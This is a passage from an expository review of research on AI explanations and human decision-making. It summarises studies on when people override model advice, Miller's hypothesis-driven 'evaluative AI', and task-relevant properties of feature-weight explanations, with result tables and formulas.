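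Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It measured agreement instead of accuracy, so it can't show that people made better decisions. It does suggest that human-like explanations carry a risk, because if they make people more willing to accept an answer, they help when the model is right but do harm when it is wrong.

### How people decide to override a model

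Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition*, observed people applying these beliefs. They had 26 people think aloud while using a model's advice, then interviewed them. Half the participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases without the model, then judged them again with its answers, ten of which were right.

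For eight of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word contributed to the answer. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar past cases, with the correct answer and the model's answer for each.

| Support | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model's answer and features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Model's answer and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

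The model alone scored 62.5%, so people with examples did better than either they or the model did alone.

In the recordings, people overrode the model for three reasons. Some already had a strong view of the answer. One rejected a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers earn a lot. Others disagreed with how the model had used a feature. The third reason was that the model seemed unreliable, for example because it had misclassified both of the similar cases. This last reason depends on beliefs about models, rather than the beliefs about the task that the theorems concern.

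Feature explanations could interfere with people's own judgment. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". When people had classified a biography correctly on their own and the model was wrong, they gave the right answer 75% of the time with examples but 41% with features. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they gave the right answer 58% of the time with examples and 72% with features. Features seem to have made people more likely to follow the model whether or not it was right.

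The examples had an important advantage because they included correct answers to past cases. These answers give information about the task that doesn't come from the model, so according to the theorems they can help even someone with few beliefs of their own. People also did more than copy the examples. Copying the correct answer from the most similar case would have been 63% accurate on income and 60% accurate on professions.

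The percentages are rough because the study had only 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of their later improvement. Practice is less likely to explain the difference between features and examples, because the researchers varied which came first.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes two broad ways to stop people from accepting wrong answers. One is to help them understand how reliable the system is, and the other is to encourage them to consider the evidence themselves. Miller (2023) argues for the second in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*.

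Miller compares two imaginary friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Most AI advice resembles Bluster's. People have to judge both the case and the recommendation, and the advice can make them fixate on one option.

Miller's proposal, called evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support, takes Prudence's approach. In an example about skin lesions, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then check the other two diagnoses in the same way.

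This format is meant to follow the order in which people reason. Miller cites research in which experts used intuition to find a few likely options and then looked for evidence on each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

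Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence, as they ignore other explanations, and that weighing it takes effort. The evidence also still comes from a model, so if the model has learned something false about itchiness, a balanced display will repeat the error.

One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence:

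weight = ln(P(e | h) / P(e | not h))

Here h is the hypothesis and e is a piece of evidence. Suppose bleeding occurs in 40% of basal cell carcinomas and 10% of other lesions. The weight of bleeding is then ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4, which supports the diagnosis. If itching occurs in 20% of basal cell carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, its weight is about −0.7, which counts against the diagnosis.

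### Trials of support without a recommendation

In the first trial, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence to help people classify house prices as low, medium or high. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also rejected the model's correct answers slightly more often than people who received recommendations.

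*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find an improvement. In this trial, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the person earned more, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

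| Support | Average score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| All the evidence | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and all the evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Evidence on request, the format closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score, but the differences in scores were not statistically significant. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence in every round. When people described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three personal characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evidence-on-request group. This suggests that the format didn't make people think harder about the case, although short written descriptions are weak evidence of what they considered. The model was also only slightly more accurate than unaided people, which left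 it little room to help.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to decide under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display summarised the patient's information, and another added recommendations, some of them wrong. Providers made correct decisions more often with the summary and recommendations than without AI. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the two displays didn't differ significantly, so the trial can't show that the recommendations caused the improvement.

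The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, and some used it to check their decision. Miller objects mainly to recommendations that fix people's attention on one option. A late recommendation may do this less, but the trial didn't compare early and late recommendations.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that overall accuracy might miss. They had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some people received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further information, while others explored evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

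The researchers also measured how well people could tell the two kinds of case apart, written d′, and how much evidence they required before saying yes, written c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), c = −0.5 × (Z(H) + Z(F))

H is the share of real themes people accept, and F is the share of false ones. Z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Two invented people show why accuracy alone isn't enough:

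| | Real themes accepted | False themes accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Less cautious person | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

If half the themes are real, both people are right 80% of the time, but the first person's mistakes are mostly missing real themes, while the second's are mostly accepting false ones.

In the trial, recommendations lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no support. Exploring evidence lowered it by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. But c was 1.16 without support, so people started out very cautious about saying yes, and recommendations made them somewhat less so. Being less cautious would be dangerous when a false yes could lead to a wrongful accusation, but it might be an improvement in a screening test for a serious disease.

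The trials don't show that withholding recommendations reliably improves accuracy, and people usually took longer when given the evidence. The approach may still suit decisions that require a person to apply a consistent standard of evidence. Most participants so far have been members of the public doing short online tasks, whereas Miller had in mind experts making important decisions.

### Finding out what the task requires

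Comparing explanation methods one by one gives designers little help with a new task, because it doesn't show why one method did better. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) suggest first finding out which properties of an explanation the task requires. In their example, a refused loan applicant may want to know only the main things to change, but a bank employee checking whether the model illegally used a feature such as gender needs to know about every feature it used, however small its effect.

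The researchers studied explanations that give each feature a weight, and defined three properties:

- **Sparsity:** few features have a weight other than zero.
- **Faithfulness:** the weights closely reproduce the model's outputs for similar cases.
- **Robustness:** similar cases have similar explanations.

They measured a lack of robustness by the largest value of

‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

among nearby cases, where w and w′ are the explanations for cases x and x′. If two applicants differ by 0.1 on one rescaled feature and its weight changes from 2.0 to 1.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the weight stays the same, the ratio is zero.

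Faithfulness and robustness can conflict. Suppose a model's score generally rises with income but has many small dips. For an applicant whose income is at the start of a dip, a faithful explanation would show that earning slightly more lowers the score. A robust explanation would show the general rise, which is more useful to someone considering a much better-paid job.

Nofshin and colleagues produced explanations with different properties and tested them on simulated users, which were small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. They then tested the resulting predictions on 156 people who passed comprehension checks. As in Lage and colleagues' experiments, the tasks involved imaginary aliens.

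| Task | Best property in simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Detect use of a forbidden feature | Faithfulness | Faithful explanations were best |
| Predict the effect of changing a feature | Robustness | Clearly best only among the better-performing half |
| Predict the output without time pressure | Faithfulness or sparsity | The advantage of faithfulness was clearer than that of sparsity |
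| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparsity | Sparse explanations beat faithful ones only among the better-performing half |

The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven held among participants as a whole and 13 among the better-performing half, and none was reversed. The groups were small, with a median of ten people, and the researchers selected the better half by their results. The findings for that half suggest what an explanation can do for people who work out how to use it, but many participants did not.

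The same approach can help decide when an explanation should resemble human reasoning. The bank employee looking for illegal features needs to see whatever the model used, and resemblance matters much less. If the explanation left out the age of the car because no loan officer would consider it, the employee would miss the kind of feature they are looking for. Resemblance also matters much less to a researcher who wants to know whether a model has found a useful pattern that people have missed.

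A loan officer who checks individual refusals needs explanations that use familiar terms but include reasons he wouldn't expect. For example, he can recognise the age of an applicant's car as a bad reason for refusal only if the explanation mentions it in words he understands. The refused applicant also needs to know what would change the model's answer, even if it seems strange to her.

An explanation's resemblance to human reasoning matters more when the reader has to do the reasoning, as a trainee does. It also matters more for a doctor testing her own diagnosis, who needs evidence about the possibilities she is considering. In these cases, an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, as long as it isn't presented as doing so.

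These recommendations extend the evidence to tasks the trials did not test. Chen, Feng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing resemblance itself, but the seven-point difference it found measures only agreement. A better test would first record how each participant reasons, then give participants equally faithful explanations that match their reasoning to different degrees. Researchers would need to count separately how often people accepted the model's correct answers and how often they caught its mistakes.
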